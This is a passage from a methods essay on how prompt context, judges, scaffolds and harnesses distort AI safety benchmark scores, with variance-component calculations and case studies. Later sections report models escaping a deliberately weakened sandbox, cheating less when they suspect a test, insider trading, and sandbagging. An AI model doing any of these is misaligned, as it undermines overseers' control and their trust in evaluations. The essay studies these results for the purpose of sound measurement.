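The standard error is the square root of this, 5.2 points. Context accounts for 94% of the error, although it was 1.5% of the variance in single results. With 200 items in ten contexts, once each, the variance is

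0.04/200 + 0.0025/10 + 0.02/2,000 + 0.10/2,000 = 0.00051

and the standard error is 2.3 points, for the same number of calls.

| Items | Contexts | Repeats | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 4 | 5.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 5.1 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 2.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 50 | 40 | 1 | 3.0 points |

Quadrupling the number of items in a single context barely helps, because the error can't fall below 5 points. Forty contexts are too many here, since they leave enough calls for only 50 items. If each item runs once in each context, the best number of contexts is the square root of (calls × context variance / item variance), which is about 11. In the main test, new pairings of item and context are a better use of calls than repeats, because they reduce the residual error just as much and also reduce the other errors.

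The usual standard error is the standard deviation of the items' average scores divided by the square root of the number of items. For the 500 items in one context, it is only 1.3 points because it leaves out the context component. A 95% interval built from it would contain the model's average across contexts only about 38% of the time.

### Which questions and contexts the score stands for

The 1.3 points would be correct for a narrower claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, draws a similar distinction for questions. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. Their estimates are nearly the same, but generalized accuracy has a wider interval because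 the evaluator might have drawn other questions. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The same reasoning extends to contexts. The 500 items with four repeats support three claims, each with its own standard error.

| Claim | Components that add error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal rate on these 500 requests in this context | Residual | 0.7 points |
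| The refusal rate on similar requests in this context | Item, item-by-context, residual | 1.3 points |
| The refusal rate on similar requests across the universe of contexts | All four | 5.2 points |

Published intervals often cover only the narrowest claim. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) lists several that include variation between repeated runs but not variation from the choice of items. Examples are the intervals for the coding-agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 and those in OpenAI's system cards. Messing recommends reading such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

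Keller and colleagues also split the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. Some of their 22 models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are valid. On the table task, these models' answers to each question varied less from run to run, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the error more on the argument task, and adding questions would reduce it more on the table task.

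Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate effects on a scale suited to yes-or-no results. The simple sum above treats a 5-point effect as the same size everywhere, which works reasonably well near 80% but badly near 0% or 100%, because scores can't go past those limits. Their models require more assumptions but give narrower intervals when those assumptions hold.

### Estimating the components from a pilot

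To use the formula, the evaluator needs estimates of the variance components. A pilot, called a generalizability study, provides them, and a decision study then puts them into the formula to compare possible designs. The pilot must be crossed, with every item run in the same two or more contexts. Each item must also be run at least twice in each context, because with a single run the evaluator can't separate the item-by-context effect from chance variation.

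Suppose the pilot for the invented case runs 100 items in ten contexts, twice each. If the data match the true components exactly, the calculation goes like this:

1. Residual. The two runs of an item in the same context disagree in 20% of cases. The sample variance of a disagreeing pair is 0.5 and that of an agreeing pair is 0, so the average is 0.10.
2. Item-by-context. Average the two runs, then remove each item's and each context's own average. The variance of what remains is 0.07. Chance contributes 0.10/2 = 0.05 of this, which leaves 0.02.
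3. Context. The ten context averages have a variance of 0.0032. The variation from step 2 contributes 0.07/100 = 0.0007, which leaves 0.0025.
4. Item. The 100 item averages have a variance of 0.047. The variation from step 2 contributes 0.07/10 = 0.007, which leaves 0.04.

Statistical software usually does this with restricted maximum likelihood, a method that also copes with missing cells.

In a real pilot, the context component is usually the least certain because it is estimated from so few contexts. With ten contexts whose effects follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the 5-point standard deviation runs from about 3 to 10 points, and adding items to the pilot would hardly narrow it. The projected standard error for 200 items in ten contexts could therefore be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.5 points. But even a rough pilot is enough to show that one context is too few. At the low end of the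 interval for the standard deviation, testing 500 items in one context would still have a standard error of about 3.1 points, more than twice what the usual formula gives.

The estimate of a component can also be negative, which Shavelson and Webb (1981) list as a known problem in *Generalizability Theory*. This happens when the context averages fall close together by chance and step 3 subtracts more than the variation among them. Software often reports a negative estimate as zero. If a pilot with three or four contexts gives a zero, the pilot failed to detect an effect, but the true component could still be large enough to matter.

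### Judges and wording

Messing applies this approach to language models and calls it total evaluation error. The safety example uses AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons. Messing collected replies to 36 of its prompts from four models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. After Messing dropped three refusals, three judge models graded the remaining 141 replies as safe or unsafe under several wordings of the grading instructions.

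| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge | 12.4% |
| Wording | Under 0.5% |

The judges disagreed mostly about borderline replies, since 94% of the replies were safe. The three sources that involve the judge account for 73% of the variance, and this share stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing removed any one of the three judges. Using three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% but required nine times as many gradings. The full experiment, with five wordings, three judges and eight repeats, required 120 times as many and cut the error by only another 5%.

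Messing treated each saved pair of prompt and reply as an item, so the tested models answered once and only the grading varied. We therefore can't conclude from this result that wording hardly affects safety scores. If a page of unrelated text would have led one of the four models to comply with a harmful request, the data would not show it, so the context component for the tested models is unknown.

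Messing's analysis of MMLU is more relevant because the tested models themselves received different prompts. Three models answered 200 questions under four prompt wordings. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and all the terms involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7%. On a scale suited to yes-or-no results, their share rose to 6.1%, which is still small. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings.

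A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the models often wrote long answers that the software cut off. Messing excluded it because all the wordings were supposed to ask for the same answer format. Including it and scoring the truncated answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share from 2.7% to 70%. The exclusion was reasonable, but it shows that the share of variance depends on which contexts are included, so a report that context explains 3% of the variance means little unless it lists those contexts.

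Messing's third relevant result concerns agents. A harness is the software that sets an agent's system prompt, its tools and the loop in which it works. Messing reanalysed 22,198 Terminal-Bench 2.0 trials of 17 models under six harnesses. The leaderboard's published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once Messing allowed for the harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16. The model-by-harness effect had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, meaning that a typical harness helped or hurt a particular model by that much relative to the other models. When two models are compared under a single harness, this effect alone gives the difference between their scores a standard error of 3.5 × √2 = 4.9 points. A harness changes the tools as well as the text, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of context composition, but evaluators who test agents have to account for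 the whole effect.

More data can make an interval less trustworthy if the evaluator holds conditions such as the judge and the wording fixed. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Messing checked how often intervals from one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 matches but only 78% with 2,000, because the intervals had narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

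Variance components don't capture errors that every condition shares, because a shared error creates no variance. In Hardy and Kim (2026), *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons under several prompting methods. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the mismatch between the ratings and how much the pupils learned. This low figure is not reassuring, because the models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and they all shared much of the error.

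### Small main effects and large interactions

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measures how what surrounds a test question affects the tested model. The October 2026 version covers 60,112 scored runs of six models from early 2026 on four benchmarks, which test social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and the handling of risky-sounding requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call the model several times and combine the results. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, another added a critic, and the third, called map-reduce, had the model split the question into parts, answer each separately and merge the answers.

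| Source | Share of the variance in single results |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

These percentages aren't comparable with Messing's, because they are shares of the variance in single results and Messing's are shares of the variance of an average. Even a share of 0.5% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points between scaffolds. The models gave safe answers about 74% of the time, so the total variance is about 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19. Half a percent of that is roughly 0.001, and its square root is about 0.03. This fits the scores, where the tool and critic scaffolds each lowered the pooled safety rate by 0.8 points and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3.

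The scaffold's main effect is its effect averaged over all models and benchmarks, so opposite effects cancel out. Suppose a scaffold lowers one model's refusal rate from 90% to 70% and raises another's from 70% to 90%. The average is 80% with or without the scaffold, so its main effect is zero, even though each model's rate changed by 20 percentage points. All of that change is in the model-by-scaffold interaction.

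Something close to this happened on the sycophancy benchmark under map-reduce. The scores are the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion.

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
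| All five | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Changes in the results for individual items can also cancel out within a benchmark. On a separate set of factual questions, map-reduce changed whether the answer was right in 30.9% of cases but lowered the average score by only 0.8 points. Padding can similarly produce a high INS with almost no change in the score.

The main effect of 0.5% therefore understates how much the scaffold can affect one model's score on one benchmark. That score also reflects the scaffold's interactions with the benchmark and with the model, and the interaction of all three, which Gringras puts at about 0.8%. Together, the main effect and these interactions make up about 3.3% of the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of roughly 8 points. The range of scores across the four set-ups is consistent with this. Averaged over the benchmarks, it went from 6.1 points for Gemini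 3 Pro to 27.7 for DeepSeek V3.2, and DeepSeek's truthfulness score varied by 47.5 points.

Some of this loss comes from missing answer options rather than irrelevant context. Map-reduce usually dropped the options when it passed on parts of a multiple-choice question, so the calls that processed those parts lacked information they needed. When Gringras restored the options on 200 bias and truthfulness items, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and the fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

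Scores also varied with question format. In a further 4,400 runs, five models answered the same items both as multiple-choice questions and in their own words. Free answers scored 4.8 points higher on the bias items, 5.7 higher on truthfulness and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 lower on MMLU. The grading method changed along with the format, since a program read the multiple-choice answers and a judge model graded the free ones, so part of these differences may come from the judge.

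Gringras also calculated a reliability coefficient for a single overall safety score:

G = variance between models / (variance between models + error variance)

The variance between models is the variance of their true averages over the universe of benchmarks and scaffolds. The error includes only effects that can change how the models compare, so a scaffold that lowered every score equally would not count. A G near 1 would mean that another set of benchmarks and scaffolds should give much the same comparison. Gringras found G = 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. At the central estimate, the standard deviation is about 2.6 points for the models' true averages and about 4.5 points for the error. Tripling the benchmarks to 12 and doubling the set-ups to eight would raise the projected G only to 0.51.

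The calculation uses only five models, because Gemini had no usable sycophancy results, so the interval is wide and rules out very little. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark changed the estimate to 0.58, and including all six models changed it to 0.37. Even a truly low G would have more than one possible explanation. The models may be about equally safe on average, which leaves little to rank. Bias and sycophancy are also different properties, so a model can resist one well and the other poorly without any measurement error. This model-by-benchmark effect was the largest source of variance in the analysis, at about 59% of the random variance. Gringras concludes that the data don't justify basing a release decision on one composite score, and the width of the interval is enough to support that conclusion.

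### The limit on what more items can do

The same algebra sets a ceiling on reliability when a test has only one judge or one context. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked it out for judges, using 350,000 judgments of up to 59 systems, mostly language models under different prompts. As the number of items grows without limit, the item terms in the error vanish, and with one judge the reliability approaches

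ceiling = system / (system + system-by-judge)

The system-by-judge component is the variance caused by a judge favouring some systems over others. Having that judge grade more replies doesn't remove the preference. Anand measured the ceiling on four sets of open-ended prompts, both with a panel of nine judges and with only the six current-generation judges from that panel.

| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items (nine / six) |
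|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 / 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 / 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 / 1 |
| Prompts chosen to separate systems well | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 / 1 |

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.8 as good enough. Anand included a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one among the nine judges, so the six are a better guide to current practice, and with them only MT-Bench stays below 0.8. The number of items needed also rises steeply as reliability approaches its ceiling. With MT-Bench's own grading instructions, a reliability of 0.75 takes 77 items with one judge or 30 with two. One judge cannot reach 0.80 with any number of items, because the ceiling is 0.798.

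The ceiling also depends on the kind of judgment. These figures come from judges who scored each reply. When judges instead chose the better of two replies, they agreed far more about which systems were best, and the ceiling rose to 0.986, though this estimate comes from only 11 systems. Pairwise comparison also introduced reply order as another facet, because a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. Evaluators who compare replies in pairs need to run each pair in both orders.

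For a comparison of models in a single context, the formula is the same with contexts in place of judges:

ceiling = model / (model + model-by-context)

Suppose the true averages of a group of models have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the model-by-context effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the value Messing found for harnesses. With one context, the ceiling is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.001225), or 0.67, no matter how many items the evaluator writes. Using four contexts divides the model-by-context variance by four and raises the ceiling to 0.89.

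## Judging which conclusions survive

Whether a context effect of five percentage points matters depends on the conclusion. It can easily reverse the ranking of two models that refuse 90% and 88% of harmful requests, but not of two that refuse 90% and 40%.

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational measurement, developed a way to check conclusions one at a time. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), Kane observed that the literature on validity explained how to collect evidence better than it explained which evidence a particular case needs. He proposed starting with the details of the interpretation. In *The Argument-Based Approach to Validation* (2013), he described these details as a network of inferences that leads from a test taker's performance to a conclusion and a decision. Suppose a bank tests a model with 400 harmful requests under one system prompt.

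| Step | What the evaluator infers | How context can break the step |
|---|---|---|
| From replies to observed score | The model refused 380 of the 400 requests, or 95% | The judge also reads the padding and misses harmful replies |
| From observed to expected score | The model would refuse about 95% of similar requests across the universe of contexts | The system prompt in the test made the model unusually cautious |
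| From expected score to construct | The model is willing to refuse harmful requests | Long inputs left the model unable to do the tasks, and some failures passed for refusals |
| From construct to decision | The bank can use the model at its help desk | Customers write in contexts outside the universe the evaluator chose |

Kane considers an interpretation valid if it is clearly stated and the evidence supports its inferences. "The model is safe" fails the first condition regardless of the data, because it doesn't specify which requests or contexts it covers.

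### A level

"The model refuses 95% of harmful requests" is a claim about the model's absolute refusal rate, which is its expected score across all contexts. Any shift caused by the test's own context is therefore an error in the 95% figure, even if every other model's score shifts equally.

With 380 refusals out of 400, the usual 95% interval runs from about 92% to 97%. This interval widens if contexts vary as much as in the invented example, where the standard deviation was 5 points at a refusal rate of 80%. The same variation in the odds gives a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points at 95%, because the rate is closer to 100%. Including it widens the interval to about 90% to 98%, which roughly supports a claim of "at least 90%" but not "at least 92%". The evaluator could also keep the narrower interval and limit the claim to the system prompt used in the test.

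### A ranking

A ranking survives a shift shared by all the models, but an interaction between model and context can reverse it.

| | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original context | 90% | 86% |
| New context, shared shift | 84% | 80% |
| New context, model-by-context interaction | 78% | 85% |

The shared shift makes both original levels wrong by 6 points, but A stays ahead. The interaction lowers A by 12 points and B by only 1, so A's original level and the ranking are wrong. An interaction can also move real models in opposite directions, as when long padding raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusals and lowered Grok 4 Fast's.

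In *SafetyRepro*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) measured how often test settings reverse a ranking. They ran three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on five benchmarks, varying the prompt template, the number of worked examples, the randomness of the replies and the scoring method. For each pair of models, they counted the configurations in which each model scored higher, then divided the smaller count by the total number of configurations. The result is zero if one model never scores higher and 50% if the two lead equally often.

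| Benchmark | Property | Share for the least stable pair | Orders of the three models that occurred, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Recognising implicit hate | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmless requests | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 25.0% | 3 |

An evaluator could have ranked the three models in any order on XSTest by choosing among plausible settings. After the researchers dropped the less conventional settings (the step-by-step prompt and the most random sampling), five of the six orders were still possible on XSTest, but no two models changed order on CrowS-Pairs.

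A claim limited to one benchmark and scoring method can hold even when a broader claim fails. On TruthfulQA, the models ranked in the same order in all 12 configurations that scored answers by their log probabilities. A claim that one of these models beats another on TruthfulQA under this scoring therefore held across the templates and numbers of examples in the study. The models were small and similar in size, so rankings of models that are further apart should reverse less often. The study also didn't include padding.

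### A change between two versions

Comparing a new version of a model with the old one is a ranking of two models, with the extra risk that the test changed between the two measurements. With T again for a version's average across contexts and C for the shift from the context used, and leaving out chance error,

observed change = (T new − T old) + (C new − C old)

The second bracket is zero only if both versions took the test in the same context and reacted to it equally.

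The direction of the change can also depend on the context. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model responded harmlessly slightly less often than Opus 5 in single-message tests, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. The topics differ as well as the length, so these results don't isolate an effect of context, but they do show that the claim "safer than Opus 5" is too vague to check.

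### The 1986 reading anomaly

In a well-documented case from American school testing, a change of context produced what looked like a real decline. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of pupils across the country to track what they know over time. Between 1984 and 1986, its reading scores fell steeply among 9- and 17-year-olds, while 13-year-olds did slightly better. According to *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), this was apparently the first such anomaly in the programme's 18 years. Officials held back the results for months while they looked for the cause.

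The Educational Testing Service, which ran the assessment, had redesigned it in the meantime. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) set out the plans, which included a new definition of each age group, four subjects, and a single spring testing period for all ages instead of three periods across the school year.

Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They couldn't rule out the changes in the assessment itself, or estimate their effect from the existing data, because the procedures and the year had changed together. An evaluator who has run every item under one system prompt likewise can't estimate that prompt's effect from the results.

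The US Education Department also appointed a panel of 15 experts, most of whom blamed the test's design and administration (Rothman, 1988, *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*). Pupils had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions, which may have hurt weaker readers in particular. The gap between high and low scorers had widened, which an analysis of averages alone had missed. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores were unusually high, because stricter graduation rules might have led some weak 17-year-olds to drop out before the test.

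One member, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, dissented, arguing that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a shift away from phonics in the early grades. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a fall in two years.

NAEP tested more pupils in 1988 to find out whether the 1986 results were genuine, because more analysis of the 1986 data could not have settled the question. This was a bridge study, which links an old version of a test to a new one so that researchers can estimate the effect of changing the test. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*.

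Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, summarises their findings. Reading proficiency had fallen only slightly between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent fall probably arose because pupils in 1986 saw the 1984 questions in a different context. The report's advice was "When measuring change, do not change the measure." It still described the results as "not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its published trend.

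The 13-year-olds' scores first appeared to have risen slightly, but the later analysis found a slight fall. The new design had apparently raised their scores a little while lowering those of 9- and 17-year-olds, so a simple correction that added the same number of points to every group would have made the 13-year-olds' results less accurate.

The advice is hard to follow for long. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) describes a lasting tension between keeping a test the same, so that it can measure change, and updating it to cover what schools teach. AI evaluators face the same tension whenever models outgrow a benchmark. But they can run an old model on a new test for as long as its developer keeps the model available, whereas NAEP could not give its 1986 test to the pupils of 1984.

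### How large a context effect would overturn the Mythos comparisons

Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems, and tested whether its models would break out. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

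These three numbers support conclusions of very different strength. The last column of the table shows how much a change of context would have to multiply Mythos 5.2's odds of misconduct, beyond its effect on the other model, to make Mythos 5.2 no better than that model.

| Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) compared with | Difference | Change in relative odds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 (3.3%) | 0.2 points | 1.07 times |
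| Mythos 5 (39%) | 35.9 points | 20 times |

Even a trivial interaction would invalidate the comparison with Opus 5.5. The difference could also be due to chance, since distinguishing 3.1% from 3.3% would take about 60,000 independent scenarios for each model. The reasonable conclusion is that the two models behaved about equally well in this test.

The comparison with Mythos 5 is much stronger. One way to gauge this is to look at peralice's experiment announcing that a task was part of a benchmark, where cheema's concern about evaluation awareness would matter most. The announcement divided the odds of cheating by 6.8 for Fable 5.2 but by only 1.2 for Fable 5.1, a relative effect of about 5.8. The result is relevant here because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards.

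Suppose that Mythos 5.2 behaved well partly because it suspected a test, that Mythos 5 suspected nothing, and that the effect was again 5.8. Without the suspicion, the rate for Mythos 5.2 would be about 16%, which is five times the published figure but still less than half of 39%. Some effects are larger. Llama's odds of insider trading changed tenfold when researchers renamed its employer, but that result came from a single scenario. An average over many different scenarios should change less, unless they all share the feature that causes the effect.

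This reasoning assumes that all three models faced the same scenarios with the same tools and instructions, and that nobody chose the scenarios because Mythos 5 had misbehaved in them, which would have inflated the 39%. If so, the claim in Kovacs (2026), *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, of a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests probably holds. But the 3.1% rate describes a weakened sandbox, and a sixfold change in the odds would make it badly misleading about another setting.

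### A threshold crossed or not crossed

Developers often have to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having the capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not those relevant to novel ones. One reason for the second judgment is that Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1.

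If a model completes a dangerous task in one context, it can do the task, provided that the grading is right and the success wasn't a lucky guess. Failing in one context doesn't show that the model lacks the capability, because it might succeed in another. To conclude that it does, the evaluator has to argue that the model wouldn't do much better in any context an attacker could create.

One unhelpful context is therefore enough to mislead an evaluator. The model described earlier found 60% of security flaws when it saw only the faulty code, but 30% when it also saw long logs. If the danger threshold were 50%, an evaluator who always included the logs would judge the model safe, however many items the test had. Padding that lowers a capability score makes a model look safer, so evaluators should be most suspicious of padding when the result suggests that the model is safe.

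The nonprofit evaluator METR words such conclusions carefully. METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR reported that it could not set an upper limit from these tests. It still judged Mythos 5 probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In Kane's terms, the test score was only part of the argument for that judgment, which also drew on past trends and a little information from Anthropic. In November, METR (2026) called it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but said it was uncertain about this.

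When a threshold applies to an average, such as a rule that a model must score at least 70% on a safety benchmark, the margin between the score and the threshold has to be larger than the uncertainty from context. *SafetyRepro* includes a measure of how often two evaluators would disagree about whether a model passes such a rule. If a model passes in 36 of 48 configurations and fails in 12, then 36 × 12 = 432 of the 1,128 possible pairs of configurations give opposite verdicts. Two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would disagree 38% of the time.

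### Rare failures

We can learn almost nothing about rare failures from a stable average, because a failure that happens once in 2,000 conversations moves the average by only 0.05 points. Testing directly for such a failure is harder than it seems when something in the context causes it.

Suppose one customer conversation in 1,000 contains a document that makes a model leak private data half the time, and the model never leaks it otherwise. The true failure rate is 1 in 2,000. An evaluator draws 20 real conversations and runs 500 requests in each, for 10,000 runs. The chance that any of the 20 contains such a document is only 2%, so the evaluator will almost certainly see no failures.

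A common rule is that after n independent runs without a failure, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Here that gives 3/10,000, or about 1 in 3,300, which is lower than the true rate. The rule didn't apply because each conversation was used in 500 runs, so the runs weren't independent. For failures caused by the document, the evaluator had a sample of only 20 conversations, enough to rule out only that more than about 14% of conversations contain such a document. If every run had used a new conversation, about ten of the 10,000 would have contained the document and about five would have leaked data.

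A high score on single tries can also overstate how reliable a model is, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants, they passed an average of 85.8% of families, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

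These five models could do the tasks, since they reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough. A claim about how well the models perform can rest on the single-try score. The lower figure, which leaves about one family in seven with a failure, is the better guide for someone who needs the right answer every time. The difference matters most in long chains of work. If failures are independent, a model that succeeds 97% of the time completes 20 steps in a row only 54% of the time.

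Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so the exam doesn't estimate how often models fail on ordinary simple questions. They also used single prompts without tools or long histories. Requiring success on padded versions too could only lower the consistent score or leave it unchanged.

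### Latent-factor analyses of safety benchmarks

So far, the construct has been something the evaluator defines and then argues for. Researchers can also look for it in the data by testing many models on many items and estimating how many underlying traits, or latent factors, explain the pattern of results. In item response theory, a common version of this approach for single items, the chance of a safe answer is

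P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's level on the trait, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models just above that difficulty from those just below it.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, by Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, fitted item response models to results from 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between the models: strictness of refusal, truthfulness, and contextual harm. About ten items, chosen one at a time to suit the model under test, were enough to recover the full score on several benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The method also detected simple cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, and cases where a provider had swapped the model behind its service.

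These results help connect an expected score to a construct. An average of two benchmarks labelled "safety" has no clear meaning if they depend on different factors, and the second benchmark adds little evidence if they depend on the same one. But a factor still needs interpreting. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that standard latent-factor models of capability benchmarks tend to produce one dominant factor that is mostly a proxy for the size of the language model. Kearns's alternative lets size influence capabilities, which in turn influence scores, and allows for measurement error. It fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the standard model and predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately than methods based on size trends.

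Neither approach can find a context effect in data from a single context. Suppose that a context raises a model's apparent trait by u and an item's difficulty by v. The formula becomes

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a((θ + u) − (b + v))))

If every item ran in the same context, the estimated trait will be θ + u and the estimated difficulty will be b + v. The fit will be just as good as if u and v were zero. A factor named "refusal strictness" might partly reflect how strongly each model reacts to the system prompt that all the tests shared.

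Psychometricians check for this problem by testing measurement invariance. A test is invariant across groups if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Researchers usually compare groups such as countries, but an evaluator can compare contexts, adding one requirement at a time:

1. The same factors explain the scores in every context.
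2. Each item is equally sensitive to its factor in every context.
3. Each item is equally hard in every context, for models with the same level of the trait.
4. The unexplained variation is the same size in every context.

If the first two hold and the third fails, an evaluator can still compare models that were all tested in the same context. It would be a mistake to compare one model's score in a short prompt with another's in a long prompt, or this year's scores with last year's if the context had changed. Full invariance is rare. It is easier to study in language models than in people, because an evaluator can give the same model the same items in every context with no memory carried over from earlier attempts.

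Item difficulties measured in one context can be unreliable. *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports an experiment with 15 models on 2,365 easy science questions, using 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of worked examples. For each model, the researchers estimated how reliably one combination shows which items are hard for it. Reliability ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, where 1 is perfect. For a model at 0.65, averaging over four combinations would raise reliability to about 0.88.

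This matters for ten-item tests, which depend on accurate difficulty estimates. Each item carries about a tenth of the weight, so errors have little room to cancel. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found that padding changed results on different questions in different models, so recalculating the difficulties once for padded prompts wouldn't solve the problem. Adaptive tests may be especially vulnerable, because they favour items that the model has a roughly even chance of passing, and results on those items changed somewhat more with padding in the same study. Audits for swapped models could also be wrong, since a change to the provider's hidden system prompt alone could shift the pattern of answers enough to suggest a new model.

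## Designing and reporting an evaluation that covers many contexts

An evaluator can run every item in one standard context or in a sample of many contexts. Using one context takes fewer resources and lets another team repeat the test exactly, but the score applies only to that context. Sampling many contexts supports wider claims, but the sample represents real use only as well as the source of the contexts does.

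| Claim | One standard context | Many sampled contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Level ("refuses 95%") | Enough if the claim names that context | Necessary for any wider claim |
| Ranking ("safer than B") | Cancels shifts that both models share, but not interactions | Averages out interactions, if every model gets the same sample |
| Rare failure ("almost never leaks data") | Can show that a failure happens, but not that it is rare elsewhere | Needs many different contexts with few runs in each, plus a targeted search |

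Many evaluations have to support more than one of these claims, so a sensible design has a fixed core and a sampled part. In the core, every model answers the same items in one published context, which makes results comparable from year to year. The sampled part uses contexts drawn from the universe of contexts. The evaluator should report the two scores separately, because their average describes a mixture of contexts that nobody uses. The difference between the scores estimates how far the published context shifts the result.

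### Drawing new settings for every item

An evaluation can sample contexts by running the whole test in one context and then again in another. It can also draw new settings for every item, a method called instance-level randomisation. *Instance-level Randomization* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to worked examples, task descriptions, prompt formats and option labels.

The method works by reducing the correlation between items. If each result has variance v, and the results of two items in the same run have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over m items is

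v/m × (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

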